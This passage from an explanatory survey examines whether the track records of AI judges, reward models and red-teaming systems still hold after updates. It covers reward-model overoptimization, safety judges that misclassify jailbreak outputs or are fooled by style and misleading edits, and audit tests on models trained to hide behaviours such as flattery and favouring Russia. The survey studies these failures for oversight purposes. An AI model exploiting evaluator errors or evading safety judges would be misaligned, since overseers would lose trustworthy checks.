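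Replacing the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with the 4-billion-parameter one was the only upgrade that gave a robust gain, and only on two of the three test sets. It raised accuracy from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky comparisons, and also improved accuracy on a sample from Chatbot Arena. On the third set, PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 model was slightly less accurate than the smallest. No new MiniMax release changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points, and none of those changes was statistically significant.

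For MiniMax, then, an old release's accuracy would have been a good guide to the next one's on these sets. But two judges that are each right on 85% of comparisons could agree on every case or disagree on as many as 30%, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. An overseer who relies on the judge for one important kind of case needs its record on those cases, because overall accuracy could stay at 85% while accuracy on them fell sharply.

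Changes to a scoring guide can also do this kind of damage. *When Rubrics Backfire*, also presented at ICLR 2026, studied edits that seemed natural and kept the original criteria. The edited guides passed the usual benchmark validation, yet in the worst case reported, they reduced the judge's accuracy by 27.9% in the domain where people wanted to use it. For example, a new instruction to prefer direct answers might work well on general questions but cause the judge to penalise medical answers that rightly express doubt.

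When the researchers used the affected judges' preferences to train other models, those models picked up the same bias, so correcting the scoring guide later would not by itself correct them. To catch a harmful edit to the guide beforehand, the overseer would have to compare the old and new versions on labelled cases from the domain where the judge will be used.

### Changes that nobody announced

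An overseer can only audit an update they know about. Most people use a large model through an API, a connection to a company's computers, and can't inspect what is running there. The company may replace the model, compress it to save money or change the software around it without changing the model's name.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 language model services every hour for more than four months. Each service returned the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which are words or parts of words. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model stays the same, so the researchers looked for sudden, lasting jumps. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 services, a little under one per service per year. None was on the 19 OpenAI services they tracked. They asked four providers about earlier suspected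 changes, but none confirmed a specific one.

This kind of monitoring costs about 14 cents a year for each service at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and it can detect a change as small as one step of further training. But only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, provided the probabilities it requires.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model from the first token of its replies. The method uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. With the randomness setting at its minimum, the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the model can make it settle on one. The researchers monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. A public notice from the hosting company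 Together AI confirmed that it had caused one of these changes by redirecting requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different model with 14 billion parameters.

These methods need no human labels, but they don't reveal whether a judge's verdicts have become better or worse, or changed at all. A harmless software update can trigger an alarm. They mainly help an overseer decide when to run a more expensive check, such as the audit on anchors.

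### Was it the judge or the product?

Suppose a company uses a judge to monitor its chatbot, and the average score falls. The chatbot may have become worse, or the judge may have become stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates these possibilities with an anchor set, a fixed set of human-labelled cases that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Changes to the chatbot can't affect these cases, so if the judge's scores on them move away from the human labels, the judge must have changed.

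The usual rolling test for such a change often raises false alarms because it is repeated so many times. It compares recent anchor scores with the original ones each time a new score arrives, and raises an alarm if a gap that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Even 27 independent tests at this level would produce at least one false alarm 75% of the time. In Li's simulations, the rolling test raised false alarms on 75% of streams of chatbot answers in which nothing had changed.

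Li uses a test based on betting, which stays valid however often someone looks at it. Scores run from 0 to 1, and each anchor gives a number

g = (judge's score − human score + 1) / 2,

which is 0.5 when the two agree. Let q be the average of g for the original judge. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the judge has become more lenient. After each anchor, the gambler's money is multiplied by

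1 + λ(g − q),

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen using only earlier results. Another gambler bets that the judge has become stricter, with q − g in place of g − q.

If the judge hasn't changed, g equals q on average, so the multiplier averages 1 and the game is fair. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the gambler's money has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 units. With five scoring criteria and two directions there are ten gamblers, so raising an alarm when any of them reaches 100 units gives at most a 10% chance of a false alarm. Li's test raised a false alarm in 2 of 60 unchanged streams.

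When the judge does change, the gambler's winnings accumulate. Suppose q is 0.5, λ is 1, and the new judge scores every anchor leniently enough to give g = 0.6. The gambler's money then grows by 10% with each anchor and passes 100 units after 49 anchors. With one anchor for every five ordinary items, the alarm comes after about 245 ordinary items. Detection usually takes longer than this because real scores vary, and smaller shifts take even longer to detect.

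A similar test monitors the product's own scores. If it raises an alarm, Li's rule allows a set number of further items, called the guard window, for the anchor test to raise one too. If the anchor test has done so by the end of the window, the rule attributes the change to the judge. Otherwise it attributes the change to the product. An anchor alarm with no product alarm also counts as a judge change.

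Li tried this on chatbot answers and on summaries, using simulated streams of 1,200 items in which the change came after item 300. In one experiment, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge. In another, the model stayed the same but received a stricter prompt. That second experiment used 200 anchors and one anchor score for every five items.

| Change to the judge | Set-up | Chatbot answers | Summaries |
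|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 200 anchors, one score per 5 items | 60 of 60 detected | 50 of 60 detected |
| New version | 50 anchors, one score per 20 items | 4 of 60 detected | 4 of 60 detected |
| Stricter prompt | guard window of 50 items | 91 of 120 attributed to the judge | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt | guard window of 300 items | 110 of 120 attributed to the judge | 120 of 120 |

The 60 detections are all replays of a single version change, so they don't show that the method would catch every other change. There was also little risk of wrongly blaming the product, because the new version was more lenient overall and the product test reacts only to falling scores. The stricter prompt is a better test of attribution because it lowered the scores and could make a healthy product look worse.

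In 53 of the 110 correct attributions, the rule identified the change in the judge but left a real decline in the product unreported. These were among the 60 runs, out of 120, in which the product got worse at the same time as the judge became stricter, and "judge" still counted as the right answer. After any judge alarm, an overseer therefore has to repair or replace the judge and then check the product again.

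Too few anchors can not only delay the alarm but also lead the rule to blame the product for a change in the judge. In another test on chatbot answers, Li artificially lowered the judge's scores. With 50 anchors and one anchor score per 20 items, the anchor check was slower than the product test, and the rule blamed the product in 98 of 120 runs. Even with the better set-up, detecting the new version typically took about 500 items. A busy chatbot might produce that many in minutes, but a judge of month-long research projects would take years to score them.

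### When the inputs change and the judge doesn't

The cases in an anchor set never change, so the set can reveal changes in the judge but not an unchanged judge's failures on new kinds of input. If customers start writing to a chatbot in German and the judge grades German badly, its scores on English anchors will stay the same.

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, created this situation with conversations between customers and online shops' chatbots, in German and English. People had rated the chatbots' behaviour for bias, toxicity and personalisation on a scale from 1 to 5. A judge graded 500 conversation turns in sequence, and an automatic process revised its prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. After turn 214, the researchers abruptly changed the mix of good and bad behaviour. The judge's model and prompt stayed the same between turns 163 and 265, so any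 change in accuracy in that period came from the inputs.

The table shows the judge's typical error in points for three ways of revising the prompt. The judge was GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, and all three methods were tested under the same kind of shift.

| Method of revision | Before the shift | Just after the shift | After the next revision | After the last revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
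| Rewrite the scoring guide | 0.36 | 1.10 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| Choose new examples | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Revise the prompt, then choose examples | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

Rewriting the scoring guide made the judge the most accurate of the three before the shift and by far the least accurate just after it, when its error was typically 78% higher than with the original prompt. The rewritten guide may have fitted the earlier conversations too closely, although Kleinkop and colleagues didn't establish this as the cause. An overseer who looked only at the record before item 214 would have preferred this method to choosing new examples, and would have got nearly twice as much error as with new examples just after the shift.

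The next revision performed worse. It drew on items 164 to 265, about half of them from before the shift, but compared the candidate prompts on items 96 to 163, all from before the shift. Testing new prompts on old inputs can easily favor a prompt that suits the old inputs, which may explain the failure. The last revision used more recent items for both purposes and reduced the error to 0.44.

Across two judges, each with six ways of revising the prompt, all 12 combinations ended up more accurate than the original prompt. For most, the advantage was smaller than before the shift, so revising the prompt restored much of the lost accuracy but usually not all of it. Faster revision also helped in a small follow-up, where the researchers revised the scoring guide whenever the average error over 20 items reached 0.4 points, instead of on a fixed schedule. This cut the error over the whole stream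 from 0.53 to 0.47.

In these experiments, the judge's maintainers received an accurate human rating immediately after every item. Real overseers would have far fewer ratings, since they would hardly need the judge if they had one for every item, and some ratings would be late or wrong. Each revision also creates a new judge, so a stream of 500 items could involve seven judges, none with a long record.

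Fixed anchors can miss problems with how the judge handles current cases, so overseers can add fresh labels on those cases. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, similarly recommends testing on both a permanent set of old cases and a fresh set of shifted ones after every update. Comparing the judge's accuracy on the two sets narrows down what has gone wrong.

| Accuracy on anchors | Accuracy on fresh cases | Likely explanation |
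|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | No important change, or one too small or too local to show up |
| Steady | Lower | New kinds of input, or a new standard among the people who label them |
| Lower | Lower | A changed judge, perhaps with new inputs as well |
| Lower | Steady | A changed judge that still suits current work but not the old cases |

A change confined to one topic can go undetected if both sets contain few cases on that topic. Anchors can also go out of date when people's standards change. Experts then have to relabel them, and the overseers have to remeasure the judge's starting gap.

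## What happens when models are trained to score well with the evaluator?

When developers use an evaluator's scores to train a model, the model learns to produce whatever scores well, including outputs that score well only because the evaluator is wrong about them. Training therefore steers new cases towards the evaluator's mistakes, unlike the input shifts described so far, which came from new users, new questions or newer models.

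This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Researchers call it overoptimization when a model's scores from a reward model keep rising but its outputs stop improving or get worse.

### How training changes the evaluator's cases

In training like InstructGPT's, a reward model first learns from people's rankings of a language model's answers. Training then makes the language model more likely to produce the kinds of answers that score highly. The updated language model writes the next batch, so the reward model now scores a different mix of answers.

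People usually measure a reward model's accuracy on answers like those it learned from, but training relies on its accuracy on the answers produced later in training. Some high-scoring answers are good and others are overrated, and training makes both more common. Answers that the reward model underrates become rarer, so overratings make up a growing share of its mistakes.

Developers usually limit how far the model can move from its starting point. They subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the model's outputs have changed. It is the average, over the trained model's outputs, of ln(new probability / original probability), so it is zero if nothing has changed. If training finds the best possible balance between reward and penalty, the result is

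new probability of y = (original probability of y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the score of output y and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one output scores β points more than another, training makes it about 2.7 times as likely relative to the other as it was before. A large β keeps the model close to the original, while a small β concentrates it on the highest-scoring outputs.

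As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a reward model scores 99% of a model's outputs correctly, and that these outputs are all equally good. It overrates the other 1% by 5 points. With β = 1, training multiplies the weight of the overrated outputs by e^5, or about 148, and their share becomes

0.01 × 148 / (0.01 × 148 + 0.99) ≈ 60%.

The reward model has not changed, but it was correct on 99% of outputs and is now correct on 40%. The average score it gives has risen by about 3 points, so anyone watching only the scores would think there had been progress. The table shows the result for other values of β.

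| β | Overrated outputs | Outputs scored correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 99% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 11% | 89% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 0.4% |

Training can make a mistake common even if it was too rare to appear in any record. If one output in a million is overrated by 15 points, the formula with β = 1 raises its share to 77%. A random sample of 10,000 of the original outputs would have a 1% chance of containing such a case. Real training may never reward one either, because it uses only outputs that the model happens to write, but a longer run is more likely to include one.

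Ten fresh labels on the trained model's outputs would almost certainly expose the problem in the first example, since the reward model has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance (0.4^10) of scoring all ten outputs correctly.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that, under this shift, a small average error on the original outputs doesn't guarantee a good trained model, because the exponential can magnify mild errors among high-scoring outputs. Lowering β brings the model closer to the best outputs but also magnifies the reward model's errors, so only a limited range of β works well. That range shrinks further if developers use an imperfect earlier reward model to decide which examples matter most. The theory covers a simple two-layer network with artificial data, so developers can't use it to choose β for a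 chatbot.

### Picking the best of many outputs

Developers can also use a reward model without training the language model against it. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This produces the same winner's curse as picking the best of 20 judges. A red-teaming search that keeps the attacks a judge scores highest has a similar weakness.

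In the illustration, an overrated output wins whenever at least one appears among the n candidates. The probability of this is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 15% for 16 candidates and 63% for 100. But best-of-n can't make any output more than n times as likely as before, however badly the reward model overrates it. With 16 candidates, the probability of the one-in-a-million mistake stays below 16 in a million, while full training could in principle make it the most common output. An old record is therefore a much safer guide when the reward model only chooses among a few candidates.

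### How overoptimization looks in experiments

The classic measurements come from OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because human labels would have cost too much, the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and tracked how the gold model scored the results.

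The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose, peaked and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two simple formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·ln d).

Here a reflects the early benefit of optimisation and b reflects how quickly it wears off. Both depend on the proxy and the method. In the best-of-n formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b), and by d = a/b the chosen answers are no better than unselected ones. Gao and colleagues proposed this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then used it to predict the results for up to 60,000.

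Larger proxies had a smaller b, so optimisation could go further before the gold score fell. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so knowing a safe KL limit for one method is little help in setting a limit for the other.

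Random error in the proxy's scores can't explain why the gold scores fell. Suppose each proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Optimisation then selects partly for luck, and the true quality rises by only

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

of the rise in the proxy score. If the two variances are equal, half the apparent gain is real, but the true quality never falls. A fall needs something worse, such as a proxy that is systematically wrong about outputs unlike those it learned from. For example, longer answers may usually be better in the original data, so the proxy rewards length, and training then makes answers longer than anyone wants.

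The experiment leaves out human labelling errors, because the gold model's verdicts are correct by definition. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that can. Ordinary mistakes by the evaluator are enough to cause all of this, even if it doesn't behave strategically.

### Does benchmark accuracy predict the result of training?

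Developers can't afford a full training run for every candidate reward model, so they compare candidates on benchmarks, which measure how often a reward model scores the right answer above wrong ones. This gives each candidate a track record on answers that mostly came from other models.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. On most of them, the reward model has to score one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. Benchmark scores were a good predictor of results when the reward model was used to pick the best of 16 answers. Across 113 reward models, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with average best-of-16 performance on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions.

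A reward model's benchmark score was much less useful for predicting the results of training. The researchers trained the same 8-billion-parameter language model with 17 different reward models. The language model began with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. Suitable reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised that average to roughly 60, so higher accuracy within that range made little difference.

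Some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores gave far worse results. The drop was largest when the reward model came from a different line of models than the model it was used to train. Results were also worse when the prompts were unlike those the reward model had learned from. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own model instead of using the finished reward model.

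An earlier study, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found an even worse mismatch. Among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the first version of RewardBench were associated with worse results after this kind of training, usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

One reason is that accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on the gaps between them. If a reward model gives three answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, its ranking may be perfect, but training gets almost no signal about which answer to make more likely. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure these gaps with reward variance, the variance of the scores for outputs the model in training is likely to write. They prove that the minimum time needed for a given improvement is inversely proportional to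 the cube root of this variance. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

Best-of-n avoids this problem because it uses only the reward model's ranking of the responses. A perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n, which helps explain why benchmark scores predicted its results so well.

To test the theory, the researchers trained five reward models on different mixtures of comparisons. Some comparisons were between outputs of the language model they planned to train, and the rest were between outputs in UltraFeedback, a public data set. They created a sixth reward model by shrinking the gaps between the ground-truth reward model's scores without changing their order. The table shows the accuracy and variance of all six, with scores on the same scale.

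| Reward model | Accuracy on the model's own outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own outputs | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| 75% own outputs | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.62 |
| 50% own outputs | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| 25% own outputs | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.44 |
| No own outputs | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| Perfect order, small gaps | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

Of the first five reward models, the one that had never been trained on the model's own outputs was the most accurate on UltraFeedback. But it was the least accurate on those outputs, which are the ones that matter in training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern trained models poorly and tended to cause overoptimization.

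The perfectly accurate reward model with small gaps also improved the language model more slowly than less accurate ones did. After one pass through the training data, the true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. The negative correlation may not hold in general, because the researchers deliberately included an accurate reward model that was bad for training. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

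High variance isn't enough by itself either. In a second experiment, with publicly available reward models, training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's own scores the most, but true quality did not rise to match because the reward model was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed from one language model to another. A reward model's record should therefore state which language model it was used to train, as well as how accurate it was.

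### Do limits and retraining keep the record relevant?

Developers who expect overoptimization can keep the trained model close to the original, where the reward model's record still applies. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty worked much like stopping early. It could prevent the later fall, but it didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the original model. Developers also have to know when to stop, and they can't judge this from the reward model's own scores, which keep rising. They could track scores from a second reward model not used in training, but it may share some of the first one's mistakes.

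The right limit depends partly on how much data the reward model learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of labelled comparisons and K is the KL limit. Once K is well above ln M, the labels contain too little information to support further gains, and more optimisation mainly risks exploiting mistakes. Extra labels raise the ceiling only slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by about 40%.

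Aouad and colleagues ran experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gain grew far more slowly than M or √M, as the theory predicts, and this held even when about a third of the labels were wrong. For the smallest reward model, it was hard to tell whether the gain grew like √(ln M) or ln M. They tested only best-of-n and a reweighted sample of existing outputs, so they have not yet confirmed the law in real training runs.

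Developers can also retrain the reward model as the language model changes. If people label fresh outputs in each of k rounds, the formula of Gao and colleagues implies an extra gain of b·d·ln k, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, about 0.69·b·d. This is a projection from the curves, and it assumes that a and b stay the same in every round.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tried to avoid the cost of new labels by reusing the old ones. Their method, importance weighting, gives each old comparison between answers A and B the weight

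(current probability of A × current probability of B) / (original probability of A × original probability of B).

The reward model is then retrained with more weight on comparisons between answers that the current model would plausibly write. In theory, with enough data, this gives the reward model that best fits the current outputs.

The researchers trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using a larger reward model in place of people. After standard training, its summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. After three rounds of training, each with a newly weighted reward model, they won 73.6% of the time. The three rounds needed no new labels and took 653 minutes on eight processors, 19% longer than the 549 minutes for standard training. On a chatbot task the gain was smaller, about three percentage points.

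Importance weighting may account for only a small part of the improvement. The researchers also updated the KL penalty after each round to measure distance from the latest model instead of the original, which let the model move further. They tested this change separately, with one run for each method.

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 59.6% |
| Standard training, with the penalty measured from the latest model | 67.5% |
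| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Changing the penalty achieved about two-thirds of the three-round gain without retraining the reward model. Just weakening the original penalty also helped, but less than the full method. In another single run, the gains levelled off, with win rates of 74.4% after four rounds and 74.9% after five.

The weights were also nearly equal. Raw importance weights can vary so much that a few comparisons dominate, so Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001 and capped them. A comparison that had become a million times less likely still kept almost 99% of its weight. Making the weights less equal did not improve results in their tests. The experiments show that training in stages can work better than one long run, but they are weak evidence that reweighting old labels keeps a reward model accurate.

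Reweighting also can't supply comparisons that nobody collected. If 1% of the original outputs were overrated, about 20 of 1,000 pairwise comparisons would include one, and the reward model might learn from them. If one in a million were overrated, the 1,000 comparisons would almost certainly include none, and no choice of weights would help. People would have to label outputs from the current model.

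Whichever method developers use, each retrained reward model needs its own track record, just as a retrained judge does. With 200 fresh labels, developers could measure an accuracy of about 85% to within 5 percentage points. A run with five rounds would need 1,000 labels for these checks, in addition to any used to train the reward model.

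## Does a red-teaming system's record hold for new attacks and new targets?

A red-teaming system combines a search for attacks that make a target model fail with a judge that decides which attacks succeeded. When the target changes, the search may miss the new model's weaknesses, and the judge may misclassify its answers.

People can check a reported success by reading the output, so a record of confirmed finds shows that the system can find some failures. When the system finds nothing, there is no such output to check, and the new model may have no serious flaw, the search may have failed to trigger one, or the judge may have missed it. How much a clean result should reassure people depends on the system's detection rate, the share of flawed models in which it would find the flaw. If the search triggers the flaw in 60% of flawed models and the judge then recognises it half the time, the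 detection rate is 30%. People can't calculate this rate from a list of past finds, because the list leaves out the flaws that the system missed.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that 20 of every 100 new models have a serious flaw, and that people check every reported find and discard the false alarms. With a detection rate of 90%, the system finds 18 of the 20 flawed models and passes the other two, along with the 80 sound ones. The chance that a model with a clean result is flawed is then 2 in 82, or 2.4%. With a detection rate of 30%, the system passes 14 flawed models, and the chance is 14 in 94, or 15%. In general, if p is the chance of a flaw before the test and d is the detection rate,

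chance of a flaw after a clean result = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

The detection rate used must be the rate for the new model. If overseers are 90% sure that an old rate of 90% still holds, and think the rate would otherwise be 30%, the average detection rate is 84% and the remaining risk is 3.8%.

Running the same system again may add little evidence, because a system that lacks the right kind of test will miss the same flaw every time. If the misses were independent, two clean runs at 30% would reduce the risk from 15% to 11%.

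### The "coin flip" audit

The judge can fail even when the search works. In March 2026, *A Coin Flip for Safety* reported an audit that compared four safety judges' verdicts with human labels on 6,642 outputs. The outputs came from five types of attack on four target models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The judges were Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier.

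On a subset of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, the judges were on average slightly more accurate than a coin toss. Accuracy also depended on the target. On plain requests with no attack, the HarmBench judge correctly judged 45% of the outputs from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma model. A stricter or looser threshold would not have helped much. On Llama's outputs, JailJudge had between a 48% and 64% chance, depending on the attack, of scoring a random harmful output higher than a random harmless one.

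Asking several judges doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. The four judges agreed almost unanimously on some requests but were mostly wrong. One judge's accuracy fell to 17% on outputs that all the other judges had misclassified.

The mistakes also inflated the reported success of attacks. Researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its outputs, so an attack that produces more outputs has more chances of a false positive. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, then 1,000 harmless outputs will produce at least one flag 63% of the time. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

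### Are safety judges really no better than a coin toss?

The audit supports a narrower claim than the one in its title. Another judge, StrongREJECT, graded all the outputs first, and people labelled only the ones it flagged. This is the verification bias described earlier, so the audit can't show how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed. The audit also leaves out the obvious refusals that most judges classify correctly.

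Suppose a judge grades 1,000 outputs. It correctly passes 900 obvious refusals but is right about only half of the other 100, which an earlier judge had flagged. Its accuracy is 95% overall and 50% on the flagged outputs. The second figure matters more to someone deciding whether to believe a reported attack.

About four in five of the StrongREJECT flags that were labelled were false. The paper reports 1,437 harmful outputs (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 of 6,642 is 22%. The percentages must be swapped, because the paper also reports that outputs became less common as their harmfulness rating rose.

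Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of harm. The labellers counted an output as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the information it gave was wrong. A judge designed to detect usable information would label such outputs differently even when it worked as intended.

The paper also proposes a filtered benchmark of the 41 requests on which the judges did best. Average accuracy on it is 70%, up from 57% according to the text or 53% according to a figure caption, both close to chance. Accuracy on new outputs would probably be lower than 70%, because the researchers picked the 41 requests using the same accuracy scores they then reported.

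Audits that include unflagged outputs find better accuracy but a similar problem with flags. For Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, two researchers labelled 400 responses to harmful requests from 150 small models, without seeing the verdicts of the judge, WildGuard. After weighting to represent all the responses, they found:

| Measure | Result |
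|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% |
| Precision | 53% |
| Share of successful attacks detected | 98% |
| Success rate according to the judge | 55% |
| Success rate according to people | 30% |

WildGuard's flags were correct only about half the time, but its clean verdicts were very reliable. Almost all its mistakes were false positives, so it would make these models look much less safe than they were but hide few failures. Multiplying its 55% flag rate by its precision gives 29%, close to the human figure. This correction works only because WildGuard missed so few failures. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used the same correction without knowing how many failures its first judge had missed.

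In an earlier audit of 1,200 responses, Chang and colleagues deliberately included many on which WildGuard and a second judge disagreed. WildGuard's accuracy was 76% in that sample and 88% after weighting. When the two judges agreed, they were right more than 90% of the time, which is far more encouraging than the results for flagged outputs alone. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) also favoured disputed cases in its sample, and two judges still matched people on 102 and 103 of 132 outputs, or about 78%. That comparison excluded outputs that people found ambiguous, which made it easier in one respect.

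### A judge that never found a success

Other judges make the opposite mistake and miss harmful compliance. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, had eight judges sort the same 900 responses from Google's Gemma 3 12B into refusals, evasive answers, harmful compliance and gibberish. A judge built on Llama 3.1 8B found no cases of harmful compliance. The reference judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 128, and a small sample labelled by people suggests the true number was about 250.

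The Llama judge still agreed with the reference judge on 78% of the responses, because most were refusals. A program that labeled every response a refusal would have agreed on 72%. With this judge, a red-teaming system would have reported a clean result for Gemma no matter how good its search was, so that result would not have been evidence that Gemma was safe.

The other two small judges of the eight also marked most of the harmful answers as evasive, while the larger judges and those that reasoned before answering did much better. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often a judge uses each label, which is free and needs no human labels. A judge that uses "evasive" hundreds of times and never uses "compliance" is an obvious candidate for a manual check.

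### When only the style changes

A new model may write differently from the models in a judge's record, even when its answers are equally harmful. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested how style affects judges by rewriting 100 outputs, 50 of them unsafe, in three styles. A person who relabelled the rewritten outputs agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the content had barely changed. The researchers also tested edits designed to mislead the judges. The table shows the share of unsafe outputs that each judge missed.

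| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story | Worst of three misleading edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% | 90% |

Style alone had its largest effect on the HarmBench judge, whose miss rate rose by 24 percentage points when the outputs read like stories. That is 12 more misses out of 50, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Llama Guard 3 did slightly better on stories than on the originals, and bullet points made little difference to any judge.

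WildGuard had the best record on the original outputs but missed every unsafe output after two of the misleading edits. The HarmBench judge had a worse record but missed only 24% and 12% of unsafe outputs after those two edits, although a longer version of one of them raised its miss rate to 94%. Nobody could have predicted these results from the judges' accuracy on the original outputs.

*Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judges by adding text that changed how a reply sounded but left the reply itself intact. For most judges, the verdicts barely changed. But one addition made GPT-4o-mini change 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", and another made Llama Guard 4, a model built to filter harmful content, change 12.3%. A second safety model, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, never changed more than 1.2% of its verdicts, which is less than the 1.5% that changed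 when it graded the same replies again.

A different grading prompt reduced GPT-4o-mini's rate from 19.9% to 1.7%, so overseers who know about a weakness like this may be able to repair it without replacing the judge. The size of the weakness also depended on the target. The same addition changed 39% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on replies from Vicuna-13B, an older open model, and 8% of its verdicts on replies from GPT-4.

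### Do old attacks work on new models?

The search has its own record of attacks that worked on earlier models. Chang and colleagues tested how well such a record carries over by giving 75 small base models the same safety training twice. Some of the base models had learned from the same data in separate runs that differed only in random starting point and data order.

Of 91 attack types, the same one was the most successful against both models in 67% of pairs built on the same base model. This fell to 27% when the two base models came from separate training runs on the same data. The ranking of attacks on one model is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on the next, even if the developer trains both models the same way.

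Individual attacks carried over much better than their ranking did. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model succeeded 93% as often on a model from a separate run. Changing the training data as well lowered this only to 92%. Old attacks are a useful first check on a new model, but trying only the one that worked best before could easily miss a more serious weakness. All the models had at most 1 billion parameters, and the results might differ for larger ones.

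Old attacks also can't show what a search misses. For that, researchers need models whose flaws they already know.

### Tests with planted flaws

Researchers can test an auditing system by training a flaw into a model and checking whether the system finds it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this in *AuditBench* with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on documents that described it or on conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which produced 56 models.

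An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each time, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The last column of the table applies the earlier formula to these success rates, again assuming that 20% of models are flawed.

| Tools and models | Success rate | Risk left after a clean result |
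|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, all models | 35.5% | 14% |
| Best tool, all models | 58.0% | 10% |
| Best tool, easiest type of model | 86.6% | 3% |
| Average over tools, easiest type | 51.3% | 11% |
| Average over tools, hardest type | 22.2% | 16% |

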